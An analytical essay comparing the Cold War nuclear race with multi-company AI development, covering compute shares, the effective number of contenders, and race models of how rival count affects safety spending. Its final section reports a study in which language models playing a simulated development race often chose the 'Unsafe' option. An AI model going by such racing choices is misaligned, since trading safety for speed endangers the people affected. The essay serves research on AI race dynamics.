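# Two-superpower arms races and AI development among many competitors: how the number of contenders matters

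## The contenders in the Cold War and in AI development

In an arms race, rivals build up their military strength in response to one another, each afraid of falling behind. The best-known case is the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. In recent years politicians, company heads and scholars have applied the phrase to the development of artificial intelligence, usually with the United States and China as the main rivals.

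Comparing AI development to the Cold War arms race implies a contest between two rivals. Governments learned most of what they know about restraining an arms race, from hotlines to inspection treaties, in dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union. Several companies in both the United States and China develop advanced AI, as do groups that publish their models for anyone to run, and smaller states want models of their own. The number of rivals may affect how much each spends on safety, how close the race is likely to be at the end, whether they can agree to slow down, and whether one careless developer can determine the outcome for everyone.

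A contender is an actor close enough to the front of a race that it could plausibly finish first or soon after. Scholars of international relations call a system bipolar when it has two leading actors and multipolar when it has more.

### Two superpowers and their lesser rivals

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986 at an estimated 64,000, not counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet Union held about 40,000 of them (roughly 62 percent) and the United States about 23,000 (36 percent). Britain, France and China had a few hundred each, and Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal, probably had some dozens. Together these four countries held less than 2 percent of the total.

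The two superpowers also had nearly all the world's intercontinental forces, the missiles and bombers that can strike one continent from another. In the mid-1980s the United States had about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and both also had large fleets of missile submarines and heavy bombers. China had a handful of missiles that could reach the American mainland. British and French submarines could do terrible damage to Soviet cities from much closer waters, but neither country could shift the balance between the superpowers. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, describes the related competition in space as a "two-player contest" for aerospace dominance.

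"Bipolar" is still a simplification. Small arsenals mattered more than their share of warheads suggests, because a few dozen warheads that survive a first strike may be enough to deter an attack. China was also an adversary of both superpowers for much of the period. Each superpower had internal rivalries too. In the 1950s the US Army and the US Air Force developed rival medium-range missiles, the Jupiter and the Thor, and the Navy's Polaris submarines then competed for funding with the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. In the Soviet Union, the design bureaus of Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei quarrelled at the end of the 1960s over who should build the next generation of intercontinental missiles, and the leadership settled the dispute by building both designs. Such rivalry could add weapons that the contest with the other superpower did not strictly require. But the state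 funded all of these organisations and owned what they made.

### The AI roster in December 2026

There is no agreed list of competitors in the AI race. Four overlapping layers of actors could arguably be included.

American companies form the first group: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX; and Meta. They are the country's main frontier developers, organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet achieved. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), treated Anthropic and OpenAI as the key players to watch, thought Google DeepMind was still in the race but behind those two in coding, and saw Meta spending heavily to catch up.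 Whether Meta is a contender in the strict sense or an aspirant is a matter of judgement. The same is true of Microsoft and Amazon, which have in-house AI efforts whose size outsiders can only guess at.

China has more contenders than the United States, and they are more evenly matched. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who worked for 35 years in technology businesses across the two countries, names ByteDance with its Doubao chatbot, Alibaba with the Qwen models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and Tencent. They make money in different ways. Z.ai earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own machines, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent by selling access to users abroad. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to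 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A third layer consists of publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are released so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Many Chinese companies also belong here, including Moonshot, which publishes Kimi. Other members are Mistral of Paris, with its Large 4, and Amazon, which released a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. These publishers are listed separately because others can build on their models after release. By Graylin's figures, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 derivative models from them. The American coding company Cursor presented an advanced model as one it had trained itself, but it turned out to be a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5. Few of the people and firms who adapt published models are contenders, since they do not advance the frontier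 themselves. However, they start with a model that would have cost them a great deal of money to develop, and the original developer cannot recall it.

The last layer consists of middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have real resources and influence. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea in this group. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* uses a shorthand, the G20 countries minus the United States and China. Leicht argues that any AI strategy needs chips, model weights and access to advanced systems, and that middle powers control none of these, so they depend on US and Chinese trade policy. They may still control a part of the supply chain that everyone else needs. Taiwan is the extreme case, though it falls outside Leicht's shorthand. It has no prospect of winning the race but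 could stop it, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

### Shares of computing power

Warheads were at least a natural thing to count. For AI, analysts mostly count computing power, or compute, which is the stock of specialised chips that companies use to train and run their models. Chips pass through customs, draw electricity and are expensive, so an outsider can estimate how many there are and roughly who has them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

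Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.) Germany, Japan and France, strong for decades in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. A newer Epoch estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of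 performance is much lower because it relies on weaker chips.

Estimates of the American advantage over China therefore differ. The May 2025 shares imply a ratio of five to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about nine to one. Secrecy and smuggling make all of these figures uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), reproducing Epoch's data on clusters, warned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The range for that estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

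A company's share of AI chips depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

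But most of that hardware does not serve frontier AI. Meta uses many of its chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents out about half of its machine-learning capacity or uses it to serve cloud customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the frontier developers themselves used, though its analyst calls these estimates more tentative than the organisation's usual work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute. Anthropic used probably a little over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind perhaps used slightly under half of the 4 million that Google had in operation, and Meta's frontier laboratory something like half of what Meta owned. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's total.

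These estimates are a year old, and the order has been changing. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be about level by the end of 2026, with five to six gigawatts of data-centre capacity each. Part of Anthropic's growth comes from renting a rival's data centres. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic also rents from Google, and OpenAI has signed with Google too. Neither superpower in the Cold War leased missile factories to the other. Because an AI company's resources can be in a competitor's data centre, under contracts that either side may one day decline to renew, any count of contenders by compute is ambiguous.

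### The effective number of contenders

A plain head count treats Google and a minor laboratory as equals. The effective number of contenders corrects for this by weighting each holder by its size. Write each holder's share of the total as a fraction s. The effective number is then

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is the inverse of the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares that economists use to measure market concentration. When all shares are equal, N is the number of contenders. For three companies with a third each, N is 1 / (3 × 1/9), or 3. When shares are unequal, N is lower than the number of contenders, because squaring gives large shares more weight and small ones almost none.

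For May 2025, the American share of 75 percent adds 0.75², or 0.5625, to the sum of squared shares, and the Chinese share of 15 percent adds 0.15², or 0.0225. The remaining 10 percent adds 0.01 if one country held all of it, and less if several did. The sum is therefore between 0.585 and 0.595, and its inverse is about 1.7. The same method works for any resource with known shares, including Segal's 2024 count of notable AI models, which lists forty from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

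| Resource and unit of count | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads, by state, 1986 | Soviet Union 62%, United States 36% | 1.9 |
| Notable AI models, 2024 (Segal) | United States 69%, China 26%, Europe 5% | 1.8 |
| GPU cluster performance, by country, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | United States 75%, China 15% | 1.7 |
| Newly acquired AI compute, by country, first half of 2026 (何) | United States 78% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
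| Compute used by the five American developers, end of 2025 (from Epoch AI's estimates) | 11% to 30% each | 4.4 |

The number of contenders in AI depends on whether one counts countries or companies. AI has about as few contending countries as the nuclear race had, and computing power is split less evenly among them than warheads were at any point in the 1980s. Even if China's true computing power in May 2025 were twice the recorded total, the effective number of countries would rise only to 2.0. The United States alone has more than four contending companies.

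The effective number of companies may fall. In a simple projection by Epoch's analyst, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow it a third faster than the world as a whole. Their joint share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. The effective number of companies would then be close to that of countries. The projection assumes that neither funding nor chip production limits this growth first, and the analyst doubts that the pace can continue without a dramatic change in the economy.

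A larger weakness of the measure is that it counts a contender's resources but ignores how the contender uses them. Chinese laboratories have worked hard to need fewer resources. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described DeepSeek's technique for reducing the computation and memory a model needs to process long texts, and noted that Z.ai had adopted it. Moonshot developed another method for the same purpose. A company with a twentieth of a rival's chips may still be near the front, much as France could deter the Soviet Union with a hundredth of its warheads. The effective number is a guide to who has the means to compete on scale, but not to how close the competitors are.

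### Companies inside states

Companies and states both count as contenders in AI development, because the companies operate inside states that can coerce them. The race is therefore nested, with companies competing with one another and the states that house them competing too. Armed services and design bureaus also competed within the Cold War superpowers, but they belonged to the state. AI companies mostly raise their own money. Segal compares the $3.3 billion that the US government put into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The leading laboratories also understand the technology better than the officials who would regulate them.

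That leaves the American government with less day-to-day control over AI companies than it had over the makers of its missiles, but it still has power over them. It decides which chips companies may export, it is a large customer, and it can punish companies. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal thinks the United States does not yet have a stable balance between the firms and the state.

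Segal considers China more settled, with the Communist Party "in command" even where the firms' interests diverge from its own. Graylin describes more independent laboratories, which compete with each other for survival far more than they coordinate against the United States. He argues that they began publishing model weights for commercial reasons: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside programmers to build on its models. He writes that even the Chinese government had little idea what DeepSeek had achieved until the company became famous in January 2025. Yet he grants that the state can direct these firms when it sees a critical national interest. It has pressed leading laboratories to tune their models to Chinese-made chips before release, and it requires companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200.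 The two accounts are compatible if Chinese companies usually act as separate contenders but act as one when Beijing chooses.

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. One objection he considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project using all of them would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI did.

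If six Chinese companies divide the 2 million equally and the five American developers have the amounts Epoch estimates, the effective number of contenders is about 7.2. If the Chinese government merges its six companies into one and the American government does nothing, the number falls to 5.2. If both governments merge their companies, it falls to 1.6, even though each country has as many chips as before. This example overstates China's position, since much of its compute serves ordinary business, and a forced merger would bring losses of its own. Still, political decisions could change the effective number more than any plausible purchase of hardware.

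### The dispute over whether AI is bipolar

Segal describes the AI world as "currently bipolar," with the United States and China dominant. He bases this on models, computing power and people, since the United States attracts the most talented researchers and China trains close to half of the world's best. He also forecasts that the middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI systems start to speed up the development of their successors.

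In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also draw on the Cold War, but more cautiously. They suggest that the closest analogue to the present may be its first years, when a range of new technologies forced governments to rethink the whole security order. Their comparison rests more on the uncertainty of that time than on its two-sided structure. They list as unresolved whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power, and much of the case for treating AI development as bipolar depends on the answer. If it does become decisive, countries' shares of compute are the right measure, and by that measure there are two serious contenders. If modest amounts of compute turn out to be enough for most military and economic purposes, the concentration of chips in America will be a weaker guide to who the contenders are.

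Some critics accept that two countries lead in AI but deny that they are running the same race. According to *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 Brookings article by Chan, industry constraints and Beijing's policy have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. A summary of the article by the university observatory Observatorio Global UDLAP lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration, and contrasts them with the American pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Graylin similarly distinguishes four types of competition. A simple race has a finish line and one winner, while an arms race relies on secrecy and denial. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. A platform race never ends, and the prize is the number of people who build on one's technology. He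 places the United States mainly in the first two types and China increasingly in the last two.

If this objection is right and Chinese companies are not trying to reach AGI first, then the race to AGI is among a handful of American companies under a single government. Unlike in the Cold War, one legislature would be able to regulate all the contenders. However, the evidence that Chinese and American companies have such different aims is mixed. Graylin himself reports that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones, which is hard to explain if Chinese companies were not trying to match them. A company can also pursue adoption and capability at once, as most of the American ones do.

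Other critics object to counting only two contenders. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that analysts have refined how they measure the American–Chinese contest but left "the two-player game unquestioned." His team examined 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). All nine had similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions and data protection, but pursued them by different methods. The team had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. Turbov concludes that hosting the talks in which rules take shape is also a source of influence, and that ASEAN has more influence of this kind than its technology would suggest.

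Documents are easy to produce, and agreement on paper about accountability is little evidence that anyone would stop a training run. ASEAN can convene countries, but it is not a contender because it has no model that could finish first. Leicht's case for the middle powers is narrower and easier to defend. They do not build frontier systems, but a superpower's plan may fail if it drives important partners into the rival's camp or if those partners refuse to adopt its rules. On this view, an agreement may need the middle powers' consent, but they could become possible winners only if reaching the frontier became much cheaper.

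## How more rivals change what each developer spends on safety

A developer that does slightly less safety work is more likely to finish first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm it too. Extra contenders can make developers more careless by increasing the advantage gained from cutting safety work, or by reducing the share of the risk that each one bears. Economists and game theorists who model AI races mostly accept this trade-off, but they disagree about how the number of contenders changes it.

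### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later papers refer to. It began as a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so safety slows a team down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI runs.

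The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap between the least and most skilled teams. At μ = 6, it gains a sixth of that gap. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

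Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are therefore in the same position and choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but the team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

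se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − s = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

The number of teams affects a team's choice about safety only by changing the downside of cutting corners. Cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or ten, but with ten rivals its own carelessness is less likely to determine whether a disaster happens. At e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is zero with one team, 50 percent with two and 80 percent with five, so the second team adds more risk than the next three combined.

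### What teams know about their rivals

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough to stay ahead. If the capability gap between the top team and the runner-up is Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s(1 − e). These are equal at s = Δ/e, where the runner-up has no reason to try. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e and still win, or choose complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

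With n teams the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no larger than e. For larger μ a correction term is needed, and the risk becomes

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

With more teams, the leader tends to be less far ahead of the second-place team, so it can take fewer precautions without falling behind. At e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

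In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x chooses safety x/k if x is at most k, and complete safety if x is above k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

Here extra teams can make the race safer. If e = 0.5 and μ = 6, then with two teams k is 1.5, and a team takes risks only if its capability falls in the bottom quarter of the range. Such a team can win only if its rival is also in the bottom quarter, and the chance that both are is 1/16. The average risk in those cases is 1/3, so the overall risk is 2.1 percent. With five teams k rises to 3, and a team takes risks if its capability falls anywhere in the bottom half of the range. But such a team can win only if all five are in the bottom half, and the chance of that is 1/32. The average risk in those cases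 is 1/6, so the overall risk falls to 0.5 percent.

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1: two teams | e = 1, μ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 6: two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 6: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

The exception, in which five teams are safer than two, occurs only in races that are already fairly safe. At e = 0.5, the risks for two and five teams are equal when μ is about 3.8, and both are then about 5 percent. The exception also depends on secrecy. If capabilities are public, the risk with five teams is more than twice the risk with two at the same enmity and μ. Frontier developers are closer to the public case than to the private one, because they sell their models and outsiders rank them. Each has a fair idea of where the others stand, although it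 cannot see what they have not released.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Adding a team in this model also adds a new source of talent, but in practice a country's companies could split or merge while its stock of chips stayed the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies that situation. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

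They also identify a critical market size. Below that size, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article from the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. The authors think this could help explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

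Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because a firm with resources to spare puts some of them into safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety with two or three developers and improve it with many.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that two players are enough to produce a race in which both deploy at a loss. Each compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. If a catastrophe would ruin both of them in either case, the harm cancels out of the comparison and only the prize is left, so both rush. Making the catastrophe worse does not deter them in this model, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at a loss. Extra firms may make such a race more likely, but a rivalry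 between two superpowers could also produce one.

### Whether each developer's part of the danger shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding developers. His model covers the period from when AI systems automate software engineering for machine learning to when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Labs therefore do not choose a safety budget directly, but by slowing down they can give safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous models arrive.

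The danger is a hazard rate, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

Let V be the amount by which total hazard, added up over the whole period, would fall if every lab arrived a month later. With N labs, each accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone lowers the total by only V/N. Delay costs the lab two things:

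- It receives its money a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its odds of winning the prize get worse. In a level race each lab wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that by about κ × 1/N × (N − 1)/N, where κ expresses how much the contest rewards an early arrival. The prize is worth Nπ times what the lab can expect to earn in total, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Multiplying the two gives a cost of κ(N − 1)π/N.

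The lab stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is above this hurdle. A rule that slowed all labs equally would be worth accepting whenever V was above r. Part of the difference between the hurdle and r comes from the hazard externality, Gan's term for the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab doesn't take into account. The rest comes from competition for the prize.

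With three labs, he sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which gives a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four. Labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing, because the other four are already at the spending limit.

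Gan takes the 75 percent for three labs as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then picks the value of κ at which three labs spend half their computing power on research. The figures for two and four labs show only how far the result moves from that starting point, and none of these percentages is an estimate of real danger.

When there are more labs, each races harder mainly because the total danger is assumed to be fixed, so each lab accounts for a smaller fraction of it. A lab's private gain from arriving a month earlier, found by dividing the hurdle by N, hardly changes: it is 2.5 percent for two labs, 2.8 for three and 2.7 for four.

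Gan also considers the case where each lab's own hazard stays the same however many other labs there are. His formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so a lab with four rivals is no more reckless than a lab with one. Total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five labs because each additional lab adds its own hazard, but he does not prove that this must always happen.

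Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further and concludes that two is the worst number of players. He also co-wrote the 2026 model in which more firms mean more danger, and the results differ because the assumptions do. In the 2025 model, each of N players decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Some level of looseness leads to a catastrophe for everyone, but nobody knows which level. Looser restrictions also make a player's product stronger. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize worth v to each of them, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. A number α describes how reliably the strongest product wins.

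When all players are equally loose, the gain from loosening slightly more is proportional to αv(N − 1)/N². The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a slight improvement is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The loss from a catastrophe is 1 + v/N, the player's survival plus its expected part of the prize. If v is 0.1, this falls only from 1.05 with two players to 1.02 with five. The main part does not shrink at all, since, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is

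1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

With v = 0.1 and a contest that strongly favours the best product (α = 30), this falls from 42 percent for two players to 32 percent for five. With α = 3, it falls from 6.7 to 4.5 percent.

These figures describe the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, for any number of players. Polborn relies on an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which seems easier for two governments than for a dozen companies. Polborn's players all face the same hidden threshold, so an additional player brings no new way for things to go wrong. If each company's system could fail for its own reasons, more companies would mean more chances of failure.

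The papers disagree because they differ on whether a developer's own haste becomes less dangerous to itself as rivals enter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That fits AI development poorly, since frontier developers all run powerful models at the same time and any of them could have a serious accident before the race ends. Polborn's assumption and Gan's fixed-hazard version are more realistic on this point. The claim that each developer becomes more careless as rivals enter is therefore weaker than the claim that total danger rises.

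### When teams copy whoever is winning

Developers may imitate whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Over time, teams adopt the behaviour of those that earn more.

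In a short race the final prize outweighs all other income. If all N teams are safe, each gets 1/N of the prize. If even one is unsafe, the safe teams get nothing. Unsafe teams divide the prize only among themselves, earn it s times as fast, and keep it with probability 1 − p. To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues add up the payoffs over every possible mix of teams. The sum for safe behaviour is 1/N. The sum for unsafe behaviour is (1 − p)s multiplied by H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Safe behaviour spreads only if

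p > 1 − 1/(NHs)

At s = 1.5, all teams would be better off being safe whenever the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, regardless of the number of teams. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent with two teams, or above 94 percent with five. Between 33 percent and these higher thresholds, teams learn to be unsafe even though this leaves them worse off. The threshold rises with more teams because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins and attracts imitators. The thresholds are the same if a setback also hurts the other teams.

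| Contenders | Risk of disaster: Armstrong and colleagues, no information, e = 1, μ = 1 | Risk of catastrophe: Gan, hazard divided among labs | Risk of catastrophe: Polborn, v = 0.1, α = 30 | Setback risk above which safety spreads: Han and colleagues, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% | 88% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% | 92% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% | 94% |

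Only the direction within each column means anything, since the columns rest on different invented inputs.

In long races, where steady income matters more than the final prize, extra teams also widen the gap between what individual teams do and what would benefit the group, but the problem is too much caution about small risks.

Inequality among the teams can also weaken the effect. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the two-team version of this game on networks in which each firm competes only with its neighbours. Little changed on a regular grid, where every firm has the same number of neighbours. But when a few firms competed with many others and most competed with only a few, unsafe behaviour fell under almost all the conditions they tried. However, the simulated populations had at least 100 firms, while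 perhaps a dozen firms are at the frontier of AI, and most of those compete directly with one another.

### Whether safety costs speed

All of these results depend on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes developing AGI without regard for safety as "faster and easier". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the Armstrong model, assumes that technical standards reduce speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead have safety advance at its own steady rate, and two firms get into danger by moving faster than it does.

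The assumption is only partly true. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and customers will leave a company whose product leaks their data. For many types of accident, fierce competition should therefore lead to considerable spending on safety, and more rivals would mean more safety work of this kind, contrary to what the models predict.

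Catastrophic risks are different because a buyer gets little direct benefit from a company's precautions against them. The same paper cites, as evidence of neglect, a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A week spent on such a test delays a release and adds nothing that customers will notice. The race models are best read as describing this second type of safety work, so a company's total safety budget is weak evidence of whether they are right.

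Rivals can also slow a developer down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms choose to deploy AI. If being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and more so when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait so it can learn from its rivals' mistakes. With many developers there are more mistakes to learn from, but only after at least one of them has deployed.

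### Races played by people and by language models

Evidence about how people behave in such races is recent and limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback grew with the fraction of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

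The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Neither of the predictions registered in advance was confirmed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

Further exploratory analysis suggests that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices.

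The rules may be a simpler explanation for why players who were behind took risks. Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose would keep the earnings from every round and had no financial reason to choose Safe. Fear of falling behind may also have played a part.

Every race in this experiment had two players, so it cannot show the effect of adding a third. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to larger groups, with language models as the players. In 180 races with three, four or five companies, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time respectively. The newer GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added, and the gap between the two models was far larger than any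 effect of group size.

The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of group size, because larger groups also had longer instructions, longer lists of opponents and different payoffs. The companies divide a fixed income in each round, so if everyone is Safe, each company earns 0.33 points in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. A model that became less careful in a larger group might be responding to the lower income rather than to the number of rivals.

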